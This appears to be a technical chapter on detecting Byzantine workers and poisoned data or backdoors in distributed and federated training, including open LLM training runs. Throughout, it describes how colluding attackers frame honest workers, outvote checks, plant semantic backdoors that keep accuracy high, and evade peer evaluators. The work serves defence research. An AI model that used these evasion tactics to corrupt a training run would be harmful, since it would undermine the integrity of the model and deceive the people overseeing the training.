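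The server draws a graph with a point for each worker and a line between two workers if their results match on every shard they share. Honest workers' results always match, so these workers form a clique, a set in which every point has a line to every other. If at most f of n workers are bad, this clique has at least n − f members, so the server can reject any worker with fewer than n − f − 1 lines. It then searches for the largest clique. If only one clique has that size, Aspis treats its members as honest and all other workers as bad.

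Finding the largest clique can take impractically long in some graphs, but it took less than a tenth of a second in tests with 100 workers. It was also easy to tell whether two gradients agreed. On GPUs, honest gradients differed by less than one part in a million, so the researchers set the tolerance at ten parts in a million. Gradients from even the subtlest attack differed by at least 100,000 times the tolerance.

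Suppose workers 1, 2 and 3 out of seven are bad, and each sends its own false results for every shard. No line connects any of them to an honest worker, so the largest clique is {4, 5, 6, 7}, and the server identifies all three bad workers. It can then use an honest result for every shard except the one that only workers 1, 2 and 3 trained on.

The bad workers do better if they cooperate. They can send matching false results for shards they share only with workers 4, 5 and 6, and answer honestly whenever worker 7 has a copy. The graph then contains two cliques of four, {1, 2, 3, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, and the server can't tell which is honest. Aspis falls back on a majority vote for each shard, followed by a robust aggregation rule such as the median. The bad workers win the vote on ten of the 35 shards: nine where they hold two of the three copies and one where they hold all three. Konstantinidis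 and colleagues prove that, with r copies of each shard (r odd), f bad workers can never corrupt more than

$$\frac{1}{2}\binom{2f}{r}$$

shards, which is ten for f = 3 and r = 3.

Under these rules, the bad workers can frame an honest one. Suppose the three bad workers lie only about each of the three shards that worker 4 shares with two of them, and send matching false results. Worker 4 then disagrees with all three, while every other pair of workers agrees. The largest clique is {1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7}, so Aspis blames worker 4 and accepts the false results for those three shards.

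The location of bad workers can matter as much as their number. Konstantinidis and colleagues compare Aspis with DETOX, an earlier method that divides workers into fixed groups of three, takes a vote in each group and applies robust aggregation to the winning gradients. The table gives the share of gradients that bad workers corrupt when there are 15 workers in total.

| Bad workers | DETOX, bad workers spread out | DETOX, bad workers deliberately placed | Aspis, bad workers act independently | Aspis, bad workers cooperate |
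|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 40% | 0.9% | 6.2% |
| 6 | 20% | 60% | 4.4% | 24.2% |
| 7 | 40% | 60% | 7.7% | 40% |

Four bad workers in four different DETOX groups lose every vote, but an attacker who can choose which machines to compromise needs only four to take over two of the five groups. In Aspis, every worker shares the same number of shards with every other worker, so choosing particular machines doesn't help an attacker, though coordinating them still helps a lot.

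The lower corruption led to better models under an attack in which bad workers estimate how much honest gradients vary and use this to design false ones. With two or four cooperating bad workers out of 15, Konstantinidis and colleagues report that Aspis improved final accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least 35% on average over median aggregation and DETOX. Most of the other methods also did well against a cruder attack that reversed the gradients. Aspis was at a disadvantage there because with 15 workers it needs 455 shards in every round, and training on such large batches can produce a worse model.

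A second version, Aspis+, is for bad workers that are placed at random and stay the same for many rounds. It needs only 35 shards for 15 workers. The server shuffles the assignments every round and keeps a record of earlier disagreements. Suppose workers 1 and 2 out of seven are bad and lie together whenever they outnumber the honest worker on a shard. They contradict worker 3 in the first round, worker 7 in the second and worker 5 in the third. Workers 1 and 2 now each have only three other workers they have never contradicted. An honest worker would have at least four, so the server rejects both. In the experiments, Aspis+ found all the bad workers within five rounds.

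### The theory of units that test one another

Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966) studied a similar problem in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, for a computer whose units can test one another. In their model, a working unit always reports correctly whether the unit it tests is faulty, while a faulty unit may report anything. Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* that these faulty units correspond to what researchers now call Byzantine ones, although the original model involved no attacker.

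In one of the 1966 examples, five units form a ring in which A tests B, B tests C, and so on until E tests A. Suppose that E reports A as faulty, A reports B as faulty, and the other three tests find nothing wrong. A may be the only faulty unit, in which case its report on B is wrong, or A and B may both be faulty and their reports happen to be correct. Both cases produce the same reports, so a single set of reports from this ring can't always identify two faulty units. But A is faulty in either case, so an engineer can replace A and run the tests again. Preparata and colleagues call this sequential diagnosis, as opposed to one-step diagnosis, which identifies every faulty unit from a single set of reports.

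They prove two conditions for one-step diagnosis of up to t faulty units:

- There must be at least 2t + 1 units. With only 2t, the units could split into two equal camps, each passing its own members and accusing the other side. The reports would be the same whichever camp was faulty.
- At least t other units must test each unit. If only t − 1 do, all of them might be faulty, and the unit they test could then be either working or the t-th faulty one.

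Hakimi and Amin (1974) proved in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* that these conditions are also sufficient if no two units test each other. For example, if seven units are arranged in a circle and each tests the next three, the 21 tests can identify any three faulty units. Preparata and colleagues also give a sequential design that takes only 11 tests per cycle but may need several cycles of testing and repair.

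In the seven-worker Aspis example, the server can't find three cooperating culprits, even though there are enough workers and each shares shards with all the others. An exact condition by Dahbura and Masson, restated in *The g-good neighbor conditional diagnosability of locally exchanged twisted cubes* (2018), explains why. For any two possible sets of up to t culprits, at least one unit outside both sets must test a unit that belongs to only one of them. Here the two possible sets are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and only worker 7 is outside both. Worker 7 shares shards with the others, but the bad workers answer honestly on all of those shards. The theory assumes that a working unit's test always exposes a faulty unit, but an attacker can choose which tests to fail.

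### Letting the server settle the dispute

A server that owns the data can break such a tie by computing a disputed gradient itself. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) shows that f + 1 copies are then enough, even if the bad workers are in the majority. The server computes at most f gradients in each round.

Suppose that three workers each compute the same eight gradients, and two of the workers are bad. Two workers report different totals, so the server asks both for the sum of the first four gradients. If those sums differ, it continues with the first four. If they match, the disagreement must be in the last four. The server halves the disputed set twice more, which leaves a single gradient, and computes that gradient itself. At least one of the two workers has given a false value, and the server eliminates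 that worker. If the remaining workers still disagree, the server repeats the process. It computes at most two of the eight gradients and needs at most 14 answers from the workers, instead of the 24 that they would otherwise send.

With more copies, the server has less to compute. Hofmeister and colleagues prove that with f + u copies, it needs to compute at most f/u gradients, rounded down. For f = 6, that is at most six gradients with seven copies, three with eight, and two with nine. With 13 copies (2f + 1), a vote resolves every disagreement and the server computes none.

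*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to entire training runs. It uses a form of refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same job to several untrusted parties and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. Here the workers are the untrusted parties and the server can be the referee. If two workers return different models, the server narrows down the dispute in stages.

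1. Each worker sends hashes of the training state that it saved at intervals during the run. The server finds the last pair of hashes that match and the first pair that differ.
2. The workers repeat the part of the run between those two points, this time saving their state more often. The process continues until the server has found the first training step on which they disagree.
3. For that step, each worker sends hashes that cover the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The server finds the first operation on which the workers' records differ.
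4. If the records show different operations, the server checks them against the model's design. If the inputs differ, it checks where they came from. If only the outputs differ, it performs that one operation itself.

With 100 saved states at each stage, three stages are enough to find one step in a million, and the workers repeat only about 1% of their training. Running the final operation takes the server about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. The hash of each saved state also covers all the operations in the step before it, so a worker can't change what it claims to have computed as the search narrows. If one worker has trained on an altered shard, its records will first differ from the other workers' records where the altered data enter the calculation, and the server can check that input against its own original.

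Verde works only if honest workers produce identical results down to the last bit. Otherwise, a harmless rounding difference would start a dispute over an operation that both workers had performed correctly, and the server would wrongly identify the one whose rounding differed from its own as faulty. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that makes every GPU carry out additions in the same order. With RepOps, training a language model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 GPU and 374% longer on a T4, which has less memory. The library supports only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU per worker.

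The method also requires at least one honest worker. In a dispute between an honest worker and a dishonest one, the server always finds the dishonest worker's error. If several workers disagree, the server can compare them two at a time, and an honest worker wins every dispute. If none of them is honest, the server exposes all but one and accepts the last one's false result.

### When bad workers hold most of the copies

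The guarantees above depend on a limit on the number of bad workers. This limit applies to each shard or computation, except in mutual testing, where it applies to the whole system. The table shows what happens when cooperating bad workers exceed it.

| Method | Bad workers hold most of the copies | Bad workers hold all the copies and send the same false result |
|---|---|---|
| Voting in every round | The false result wins, and the honest workers appear to be at fault | The server accepts the false result |
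| Extra copies after a dispute | The false result wins, and the server excludes honest workers | There is no dispute, and the server accepts the false result |
| Agreement graph | The false result can win, and the server may blame honest workers | The server accepts the false result unless disagreements on other shards expose the workers |
| Mutual testing | Faulty units can pass one another and accuse the working ones | No working unit is left to report a fault |
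| Recomputation by the server, including Verde | The honest result wins | There is no dispute, and the server accepts the false result |

Suppose each worker is bad with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If three workers compute the same result, most of them are bad with probability 21.6%, and all of them are bad with probability 2.7%. With seven workers, these probabilities fall to 12.6% and 0.02%. Adding workers therefore helps much more when the server can settle disputes itself, since it then needs only one good worker, than when it relies on a majority vote.

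Excluding workers by majority vote can also make a wrong assumption about f much more damaging. Suppose f is set to 1, but B and C are both bad and only A is honest. A and B return different results, C's result matches B's, and the server excludes A. The server then lowers f to zero, as if it had removed the only bad worker, and accepts single, unchecked results from B and C for the rest of training.

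The percentages above also assume that workers become faulty independently. Arun and colleagues warn that workers may collude or suffer related faults, for example because they rent machines in the same data centre. An intruder there could corrupt every copy of a shard, so the server should choose workers run by different operators for each shard.

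## Testing each worker's model on other workers' data

A federated server has no training data to copy, but it can send one worker's update to others. In peer evaluation, a worker adds another worker's update to the current model, tests the result on its own examples and reports how well the model performs. If one worker's coats are labeled "shirt", its update will make the model misclassify other workers' coats, and those workers will detect the error because their coats are labeled correctly.

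Unlike a comparison of copies, testing a model on other workers' data can catch poison that was in a shard from the start. It is less exact, because nobody knows in advance what an honest update from private data should look like. The server also has to trust evaluators who may lie, and it has to show them updates that may reveal private data.

### From updates to sub-models

The 2019 scheme by Zhao and colleagues relies on a trusted server, which tests small averages of updates in five steps.

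1. The server chooses K workers for the round. They train on their own data and send back their updates.
2. The server shuffles the updates and averages them in groups of u, which gives d = K/u "sub-models".
3. It sends each sub-model to e evaluators, chosen at random from the same K workers. No evaluator receives a sub-model that contains its own update, because it could lie to protect itself. None receives more than a fixed number of sub-models, so that no single worker holds up the round.
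4. Each evaluator runs the sub-model on its own examples and reports, for each class, whether the sub-model classifies it correctly. A sub-model is suspect if it is much less accurate than the current global model.
5. The server counts how many evaluators reported a problem with each sub-model, lowers the weight of the suspect ones and merges them all.

Evaluators give only yes-or-no answers in their reports. If they reported how many examples the sub-model got right, a malicious evaluator could claim an enormous number and outweigh all the others.

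Testing updates in groups reduces traffic and also hinders an attacker who multiplies a poisoned update so that it survives averaging. With 50 updates in a round, the attacker would multiply by 50. In a sub-model of five updates, the poison is then ten times too strong and damages ordinary accuracy, which the evaluators can detect. Multiplying by five would give the sub-model the right amount of poison, but averaging ten sub-models would dilute it to a tenth. In tests with a factor of ten, Zhao and colleagues found that the attacker could keep both backdoor and ordinary accuracy high only when the sub-model contained exactly ten updates. This protection matters less against an attacker who controls many workers, because that attacker has less need to multiply updates.

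### How reports lower a sub-model's weight

If r of the e evaluators report a problem, the sub-model's weight is

$$c=\max\left(v\left[1-\frac{4(r-1)^2}{(e-2)^2}\right],\,0\right)$$

where v is the weight after a single report. This is a rearranged form of the published formula. Its graph is an upside-down parabola with its peak at r = 1, so the weight falls slowly at first and then faster, reaching zero when half the evaluators have complained. With ten evaluators and v = 0.5, one to five reports give weights of 0.50, 0.47, 0.38, 0.22 and 0. A lone report may be a mistake, so the sub-model keeps some influence, while agreement among several evaluators removes it.

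With three evaluators, one report halves the weight and two reduce it to zero. The formula works only when there is at least one report. For e = 3 and r = 0 it gives zero, which would discard every unreported sub-model, so the server must give those full weight separately. The formula also fails for e = 2, where it divides by zero.

The server multiplies each sub-model by its weight, adds the results and divides by d. It should do this with the changes in the parameters rather than the parameters themselves. Otherwise, halving the weight of one full model out of ten would shrink all the merged parameters by about 5%.

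Zhao and colleagues chose v by experiment, using ten sub-models, one of which carried a successful backdoor. The attack still worked at a weight of 0.75, but at 0.5 the backdoor succeeded on only about 15% of the inputs it was meant for.

### When evaluators lie

A poisoned sub-model escapes any penalty if all its evaluators are malicious and report nothing. If M of the K workers are malicious and all of them send poisoned updates, the probability that a sub-model contains poison and has exactly t malicious evaluators is

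$$P=\sum_{i=1}^{u}\frac{\binom{M}{i}\binom{K-M}{u-i}}{\binom{K}{u}}\times\frac{\binom{M-i}{t}\binom{K-M-u+i}{e-t}}{\binom{K-u}{e}}$$

The left-hand fraction is the chance that exactly i of the group's u updates are poisoned. That leaves M − i malicious workers among the K − u outside the group, and the right-hand fraction is the chance that t of the e evaluators are malicious.

With 100 workers, ten of them malicious, groups of ten and three evaluators, a group contains exactly one poisoned update with probability 0.408. Nine of the 90 workers outside that group are then malicious, and the chance that all three evaluators are among those nine is 84 in 117,480, or about 0.0007. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 0.0003, which Zhao and colleagues report and call negligible. The risk is much larger with more malicious workers.

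| Malicious workers out of 100 | Exactly one poisoned update, and only malicious evaluators | Only malicious evaluators, given exactly one poisoned update | At least one poisoned update, and only malicious evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| 30 | 0.0035 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| 50 | 0.0011 | 0.157 | 0.121 |

The figures for groups with exactly one poisoned update and only malicious evaluators fall as the number of malicious workers rises from 30 to 50, because groups with just one poisoned update become rare. When half the workers are malicious, an average of 1.2 of the ten sub-models in each round contain at least one poisoned update and escape detection.

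With three evaluators, an attacker who controls two of them can still partly succeed, because the one honest report only halves the sub-model's weight. If the group has one poisoned update, the probability that at least two of its evaluators are malicious is 2.6% with 10 malicious workers, 24% with 30 and 57% with 50.

Evaluators can also falsely report a clean sub-model, and two reports are enough to remove it. With ten malicious workers, a clean group of ten has a 3.2% chance of being assigned at least two of them. The server only counts reports, so it can't distinguish a false accusation from a true one.

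### What the 2019 tests covered

Zhao and colleagues tested label flipping on two datasets. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, malicious workers relabelled every 1 as a 5. In KDDCup, a set of 494,020 network records in 23 classes, they gave 2% of examples the false label "Normal". The researchers also used CIFAR-10 photographs to test semantic backdoors, which respond to a natural feature of the image rather than an added patch. Cars that were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall were labelled "bird".

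Backdoors planted before the global model reached 90% ordinary accuracy disappeared within 20 rounds, so the remaining tests used models that had already reached that level.

The networks were small even for 2019, so sending them out for testing created little traffic. In each round, the server chose 50 of 100 workers and formed ten sub-models. Ten workers acted as evaluators and tested three sub-models each, so each sub-model went to three evaluators and the server sent 30 copies in total. These came to 110.1 MB for the smaller network, at 3.67 MB per copy, and 190.2 MB for the larger one. For a model with a billion parameters at two bytes each, 30 copies would total 60 GB.

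### Choosing evaluators who have the right classes

Random assignment works when every worker has examples of every class. If a worker has only images of cats and dogs, it can't detect that a sub-model has learned to label coats as shirts. Worse, it might report an unpoisoned sub-model as suspect because the workers that trained it had no images of cats.

For non-IID data, Zhao and colleagues have each worker first tell the server which classes it has enough examples of, such as more than 100 pictures of cars. The server then picks evaluators so that every class of a sub-model gets e reports, and each evaluator reports only on its own classes. A worker with the digits 1, 3 and 4 can report on all three, so the server can send the sub-model to fewer workers. In one example, four workers are enough for two reports on every digit.

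Rare classes limit the number of sub-models, d. The server counts how many of the chosen workers have enough examples of each class and sets d to the smallest count. If 15 workers have enough birds, 12 have enough cars and nine have enough ships, the server forms nine sub-models, so the groups have to be larger than they would be with 12 or 15 sub-models.

The researchers tested this on data sorted by class, as McMahan and colleagues had done, so that no worker had more than two classes. They assumed that several workers hold each class. If only four workers have a class and two of them are malicious, two randomly chosen evaluators are both malicious one time in six. A malicious worker can also improve its chances by claiming to have a rare class, since the server can't check what data it holds. The server also learns something about each worker's private data from the class lists, and honest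 workers with unusual data may still look suspicious to their evaluators.

### Small groups and privacy

Large groups make it harder to identify a malicious worker, and rejecting a group also discards the updates of its honest workers. The table shows how often a group contains no poisoned updates, assuming there are 100 workers and each malicious one sends a poisoned update.

| Updates per group | Clean groups with 10 malicious workers | Clean groups with 30 malicious workers |
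|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 81% | 49% |
| 5 | 58% | 16% |
| 10 | 33% | 2% |

With 30 malicious workers and groups of ten, a server that removed every poisoned sub-model would usually have nothing left to merge. Testing updates one at a time would avoid this, but would give evaluators the most information about each worker's data. Even averaging two updates offers little protection, because a malicious contributor working with an evaluator can double the average and subtract its own update to recover the other worker's exact update.

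Zhao and colleagues reduce the leak with differential privacy, which means adding enough random noise that an observer can learn little about whether any particular worker took part. The server adds noise to each sub-model before sending it out. In their tests, noise with a variance below 0.003 had no significant effect on accuracy. Smaller groups need more noise for the same protection because each update makes up more of the average. Too much noise hides the effects evaluators are looking for. The server must also add noise to the merged model before publishing it, so each update loses some privacy twice per round.

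### Testing only the merged model

Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol in which workers disguise their updates so that the server can calculate only the total. The server therefore can't send out individual updates, or groups of them, for testing. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), workers test the merged model instead.

After each round, the server sends the new model and a series of recently accepted models to ten randomly chosen validators. Each validator runs all the models on its own data. For every class, it measures how often each model assigns examples from that class to other classes and how often it assigns examples from other classes to that class. With ten classes, this gives 20 error rates per model. The validator calculates how each rate changed from one model to the next and votes to reject the new model if its latest changes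 are unusually far from the earlier ones. A backdoor that makes the model classify certain cars as birds may also slightly change how it classifies other cars or birds, even if overall accuracy stays the same.

If at least q validators vote to reject, the server discards the whole round and goes back to the previous model. The quorum q must allow for liars and for honest validators whose data don't reveal the problem. If two of ten validators are liars and four of the eight honest ones notice a backdoor, a quorum of three or four works. A quorum of five is too high to reject the backdoor, and a quorum of two is so low that the liars can reject every clean model. With three liars, a suitable quorum exists only if at least four of the seven honest validators notice the backdoor.

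The researchers tested this with a single attacker who planted a backdoor for images of cars with striped backgrounds, none of which appeared in the validators' data. With a history of 20 changes between models, the validators caught every attack on CIFAR-10 and wrongly rejected 2–3% of clean models. A server testing alone on its smaller dataset wrongly rejected 11–19%. On a collection of handwritten characters, the validators caught every attack with a history of 20 but none with a history of ten.

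An attacker can run the same test on its own data and send only updates that pass. Andreina and colleagues found that testing on other workers' data still caught most of these updates, because the attacker couldn't predict how the model would behave on data the attacker had never seen. When the server voted along with the validators, they caught all of them. Each validator's model history took up about 200 MB, at 10 MB per model. The researchers estimate that compression could reduce the total to 20 MB.

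If the server tests the merged model, rejecting a round discards every honest update in it. The test also doesn't identify the worker responsible, so the same attacker can spoil the next round. Testing sub-models avoids both problems.

### Why workers should not score themselves

A worker can measure its own contribution without breaking secure aggregation by subtracting its update from the merged model and measuring how much accuracy drops. But nobody else can do this subtraction, so the server can't verify the score the worker reports.

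In *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) propose scoring each worker using only other workers' reports. Suppose that workers A, B and C train a model together. B reports how much the updates from A and C together improve the model, and C reports the same for A and B. Both reports include A's contribution, so their sum reflects A's contribution more than B's or C's. The full method combines these reports with comparisons between the merged model and models that contain only one worker's update. All workers measure accuracy on a test set that the server provides.

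Worker A can't change its own total, but it can lower everyone else's. If all three workers truthfully report an improvement of 1 for each of the others' models, each total is 2 and each worker gets a third of the credit. If A instead reports 0 for both, the totals become 2, 1 and 1, and A gets half. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume that workers are selfish about their scores but train honestly and don't collude, so their method is better suited to hospitals sharing rewards than to a network that may contain saboteurs.

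They also note that testing selected groups under secure aggregation makes each worker less anonymous, because the server learns the totals for smaller sets of workers. Zhao and colleagues face the same conflict with small sub-models.

### Looking inside the model

Accuracy is a weak test for poisoned models that were trained to stay accurate. In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) tested the scheme of Zhao and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with nine malicious workers out of 20. The attackers planted a semantic backdoor while keeping their models close to the honest global model. The backdoor worked on every targeted input, but ordinary accuracy was 61.2%, compared with 62.0% without an attack, which left the evaluators almost no drop to detect. In a separate test of *BaFFLe* against the same type of attack, the backdoor worked 80% of the time. The designers of a rival defence ran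 these tests under harder conditions than the original ones, but the results show how much the earlier findings depended on attackers who did little to avoid detection.

*CrowdGuard* compares the outputs of the models' inner layers. A neural network processes an image in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for the next. For an ordinary image, a backdoored model may give the same final answer as one without a backdoor even though its inner layers produce different numbers. Each validator checks every worker's model for these differences.

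1. It runs its own examples through the global model and each worker's model and records the output of every layer.
2. For each layer, it measures how far the worker's model has moved from the global one, in both the size and the direction of the output. It divides this by the same measurement for its own model, which it knows to be honest.
3. It averages the results for each class and reduces them to a single number per model, chosen to spread the models out as much as possible.
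4. It tests whether the numbers above the median are distributed like those below it. If they aren't, it splits the models into two clusters, marks the smaller one as poisoned and repeats the test on the rest.

The repetition helps when attackers plant several different backdoors, because the models carrying each one may form a separate small cluster. The validator stops before marking half the models.

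A simple majority vote on each model is fragile when nearly half the validators are dishonest. With nine dishonest validators and 11 honest ones, a single mistake by an honest validator about a poisoned model produces a 10–10 tie. Rieger and colleagues therefore have the server compare whole ballots, each containing one validator's votes on all the models. The server splits the ballots into two clusters, discards the smaller cluster and adopts the most common ballot in the larger one. If the nine dishonest validators submit similar false ballots, those ballots end up together in the smaller cluster. Scattered mistakes by honest validators then have little effect, as long as enough of the others submit identical ballots.

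Validators receive complete individual models, which would normally expose the data they were trained on. *CrowdGuard* keeps the models inside protected hardware on the validator's machine, where even the machine's owner can't read them. But the owner supplies the test data, so a malicious owner can make an unaltered program produce a false vote by giving it false data. The hardware therefore only keeps the models secret, and the server still needs the clustering to handle false votes.

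Rieger and colleagues report that *CrowdGuard* identified every poisoned model and wrongly rejected none in tests with up to 49 malicious workers out of 100 and with attackers who knew about the defence, except in the first round. It accepted all the poisoned models in that round, when the model's parameters were still random, but the backdoor had no effect. Testing 20 models took each validator an average of 29.5 seconds inside the protected hardware, compared with 12.8 seconds on an unprotected GPU. The guarantee holds only if most validators are honest and the hardware doesn't leak data, and the analysis excludes known attacks that extract data from such hardware.

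### Comparing suspected triggers

Evaluators can also try to work out what triggers a backdoor and then compare their findings. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to decentralised learning, where there is no server and workers exchange models directly with a few neighbours. In its method, ARGUS, each worker first searches for a small patch that makes a neighbour's model assign images to one particular class. If the worker finds a patch that works often enough, it asks that neighbour's other neighbours whether they found a similar one.

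On its own, the search produces many false alarms. A worker with mostly cat pictures sends a model that leans towards "cat", and a neighbour may find a patch that exploits this. Because neighbours have different data, the patches they find for such a model look random and differ from each other. If the model has a real backdoor, their patches resemble each other because they all come from the same trigger.

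In a test with 16 workers, two of them malicious, and very uneven CIFAR-10 data, workers that relied only on their own searches rejected 82% of the models they received. Comparing patches reduced this to 14%. The backdoor's success rate was 78.0% without a defence and 6.9% with ARGUS, which also kept accuracy within three percentage points of a hypothetical defence given the attackers' identities.

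Malicious neighbours can protect each other by saying they found nothing, or frame an honest worker by confirming a false alarm. ARGUS rejects a model only after a fixed number of neighbours have confirmed the patch. This number has to be higher than the expected number of malicious neighbours, so that they can't frame anyone by themselves, but low enough for the honest neighbours to reach. The method looks only for small patches, and Biswas and colleagues leave semantic backdoors as an open problem.

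### A judge that the workers choose

*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) also replaces the central server, but its workers don't use private data for testing. Each worker trains a "judge model" to recognise normal training. To do this, the worker repeatedly trains the main model on a clean public dataset, records how the gradients behave and summarises each run in 45 numbers, such as averages and ranges. It then uses these summaries to build an isolation forest, a standard tool that flags unusual data points by how easily random splits separate them from the rest.

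The workers then vote to choose one judge. Each worker runs every judge on clean public data and votes for those that correctly report nothing unusual. The workers encrypt their votes so that they can add them up without reading individual votes, which prevents anyone from adjusting a vote after seeing the others. The judge with the most votes then examines every worker's update, and the workers include an update in the average only if more than half of the workers accept it.

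In this election, the workers test the judges only on clean data, so a malicious judge that approves everything would get a perfect score. The workers could catch such a judge by including some deliberately poisoned examples in the test.

In tests with 50 to 150 workers learning to tell cats from dogs, a quarter of the workers labelled some of their dogs as cats, poisoning 35% of their data. In training runs of six or more passes through the data, the judge caught 95–100% of the poisoned updates. Its F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was mostly 70–75%. With 100 workers, a judge with that score that caught all 25 malicious workers would also reject about 17 to 21 of the 75 honest ones. Accuracy stayed above 98% with up to 35% malicious workers, but the task was easy and the network had already been trained on other images. The method needs a clean public dataset that is similar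 to the private data, and many federated projects don't have one.

### Scoring contributions to language models

The most ambitious use of peer evaluation is in open projects that train language models over the internet. Anyone can join, and the project pays participants in cryptocurrency for useful updates. The training text is public, so peer evaluation raises few privacy concerns.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a scoring system called Gauntlet. Evaluators, called validators, measure how much each update reduces the model's loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. For model θ, update Δ and a sample of text D, the score is

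$$\text{score}(\Delta,D)=L(\theta,D)-L(\theta-\beta\Delta,D)$$

where β is a small step size. A positive score means that the update helped. The researchers keep β below the normal learning rate, because a single worker's update is noisier than an average and a large step often makes the loss worse.

Each validator calculates a worker's score twice, once on random text and once on text it assigned to that worker for the round. If the loss falls from 3.00 to 2.98 on the random text and to 2.97 on the assigned text, the worker probably trained on its assignment. A worker that copied someone else's update would not consistently score higher on its assigned text. The validator records only which score was higher and keeps a running average over many rounds. This average approaches 1 for workers that always do better on their assigned text and stays near 0 for copiers.

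The scores on random text vary too much between rounds to compare directly, and a validator in the 2025 run could test only five workers per round. Gauntlet therefore ranks the workers tested together and uses the ranking to update each one's long-term rating, as in chess. It multiplies this rating by the running average, so a copier with excellent updates still earns almost nothing. Gauntlet also runs quick checks on more of the workers for late, malformed or out-of-date submissions, and each failure cuts the running average by a quarter.

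Requiring identical results, as Verde does, would be stricter, but Gauntlet's designers want participants to process extra data or improve their training settings, and a score based on loss rewards both. In each of the 20,000 rounds of the 2025 run, Gauntlet averaged the updates of the 15 highest-scoring workers. The resulting 1.2-billion-parameter model scored about the same on three standard tests as a model trained conventionally for the same number of steps.

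Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. At least 70 participants contributed. On average, 24.4 were active at each step and the system accepted updates from 16.9, with a limit of 20 per step. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text.

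These runs show that scoring by loss can keep a large open project progressing, but they didn't test how well it detects poison. The controlled simulations in the 2025 paper covered a worker that processed extra data and one that had fallen three steps behind. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet can miss malicious behaviour that doesn't affect its scores, and that a worker with a good rating can send one harmful update before the rating falls. To limit the damage, they scale all updates to the same size before merging, so no worker can dominate by sending huge numbers.

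The assigned-text test can catch a worker whose own copy of the text has changed, because training on different text should reduce the loss on the original by less. But if the assigned text was already poisoned in the shared source, a worker that learns the poison well gets a better result on that text, and Gauntlet counts this as evidence of honest work.

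## Comparing workers' datasets before the main model is trained

A server can judge each worker's whole dataset once and apply the result throughout training, whereas peer tests measure the accuracy of updates in every round. Judging the data once suits data poisoning because a poisoned shard usually stays the same between rounds. The simplest method is to leave out each worker's data in turn, retrain the model, and check whether it improves.

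### Leaving one party out

*Cerebro* (Zheng, Deng et al., 2021) describes a system for organisations that want to train a model together without showing one another their data, such as banks trying to detect money laundering. The system uses secure multi-party computation, cryptographic protocols that let several parties calculate a result from their combined data without learning anything else. Because the parties cannot inspect one another's data, one of them could contribute almost nothing and still receive the model. To guard against this, they can agree beforehand to have the system train one model for each party, leaving out that party's data, and measure each model's accuracy on test data from everyone. The party whose data was left out of the most accurate model has contributed least, and the others can withhold the final model from it.

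Zheng and colleagues propose this as a rule for releasing the model. In *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning*, Liao, Li and Nadkarni (2024) treat it as an audit for malicious data, which makes a party suspect if the model performs significantly better without that party's data. The improvement has to be significant because one model will always perform best, even if every party is honest.

With m parties, the audit takes m + 1 trainings: one with all the data and one without each party. The number of trainings therefore grows linearly when one party is left out at a time, although Liao and colleagues write that it grows factorially. If the parties have equal amounts of data, each of the m extra trainings uses (m − 1)/m of the total, so the audit takes m times as much computation as a single training. For ten parties, that means 11 trainings and ten times the computation. This is a heavy burden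 under secure computation, which Zheng and colleagues say is not yet practical for all learning tasks.

A more basic weakness is that two parties whose data is poisoned in the same way can help each other avoid detection. Suppose there are five parties, A to E, and a model that gives hooded coats whichever label is most common in its training data. Each honest party has 20 pictures of hooded coats labelled "coat", and each poisoned party has 100 labelled "shirt".

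| Left out | Labels if only A is poisoned | Model's answer | Labels if A and B are poisoned | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 coat, 100 shirt | Shirt | 60 coat, 200 shirt | Shirt |
| A | 80 coat, 0 shirt | Coat | 60 coat, 100 shirt | Shirt |
| B | 60 coat, 100 shirt | Shirt | 60 coat, 100 shirt | Shirt |
| C, D or E | 60 coat, 100 shirt | Shirt | 40 coat, 200 shirt | Shirt |
| A and B | 60 coat, 0 shirt | Coat | 60 coat, 0 shirt | Coat |

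If only worker A's dataset is poisoned, the model improves when the server leaves it out, and the audit identifies A as the source. If worker B's dataset contains the same poison, leaving out any single dataset doesn't change the result. The server would have to test pairs until it left out A and B together. Testing every pair takes ten more training runs with five workers and 1,225 more with 50. With 250 workers, 50 of them with poisoned data, there are more than 10⁵³ possible groups of 50.

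### Auditing the data after a backdoor appears

Like other accuracy tests, leaving parties out is a poor way to find backdoors. Zheng and colleagues point out that whoever writes an accuracy check would need to know the trigger already or try every possible input. They instead make the parties accountable later. Before training, each party publishes a commitment to its data. This is a string that reveals nothing about the data, but the party can't later match it to a different dataset. The training program stops if any party's input doesn't fit its commitment.

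Suppose several car companies have trained a model together, and one company's car misreads a stop sign with a certain pattern on it as a speed limit sign. That company can call in an auditor, who runs a secure computation with each of the other companies. Without revealing the data to the auditor, the computation confirms that each of these companies is supplying the data it committed to, then searches those data for examples that resemble the sign.

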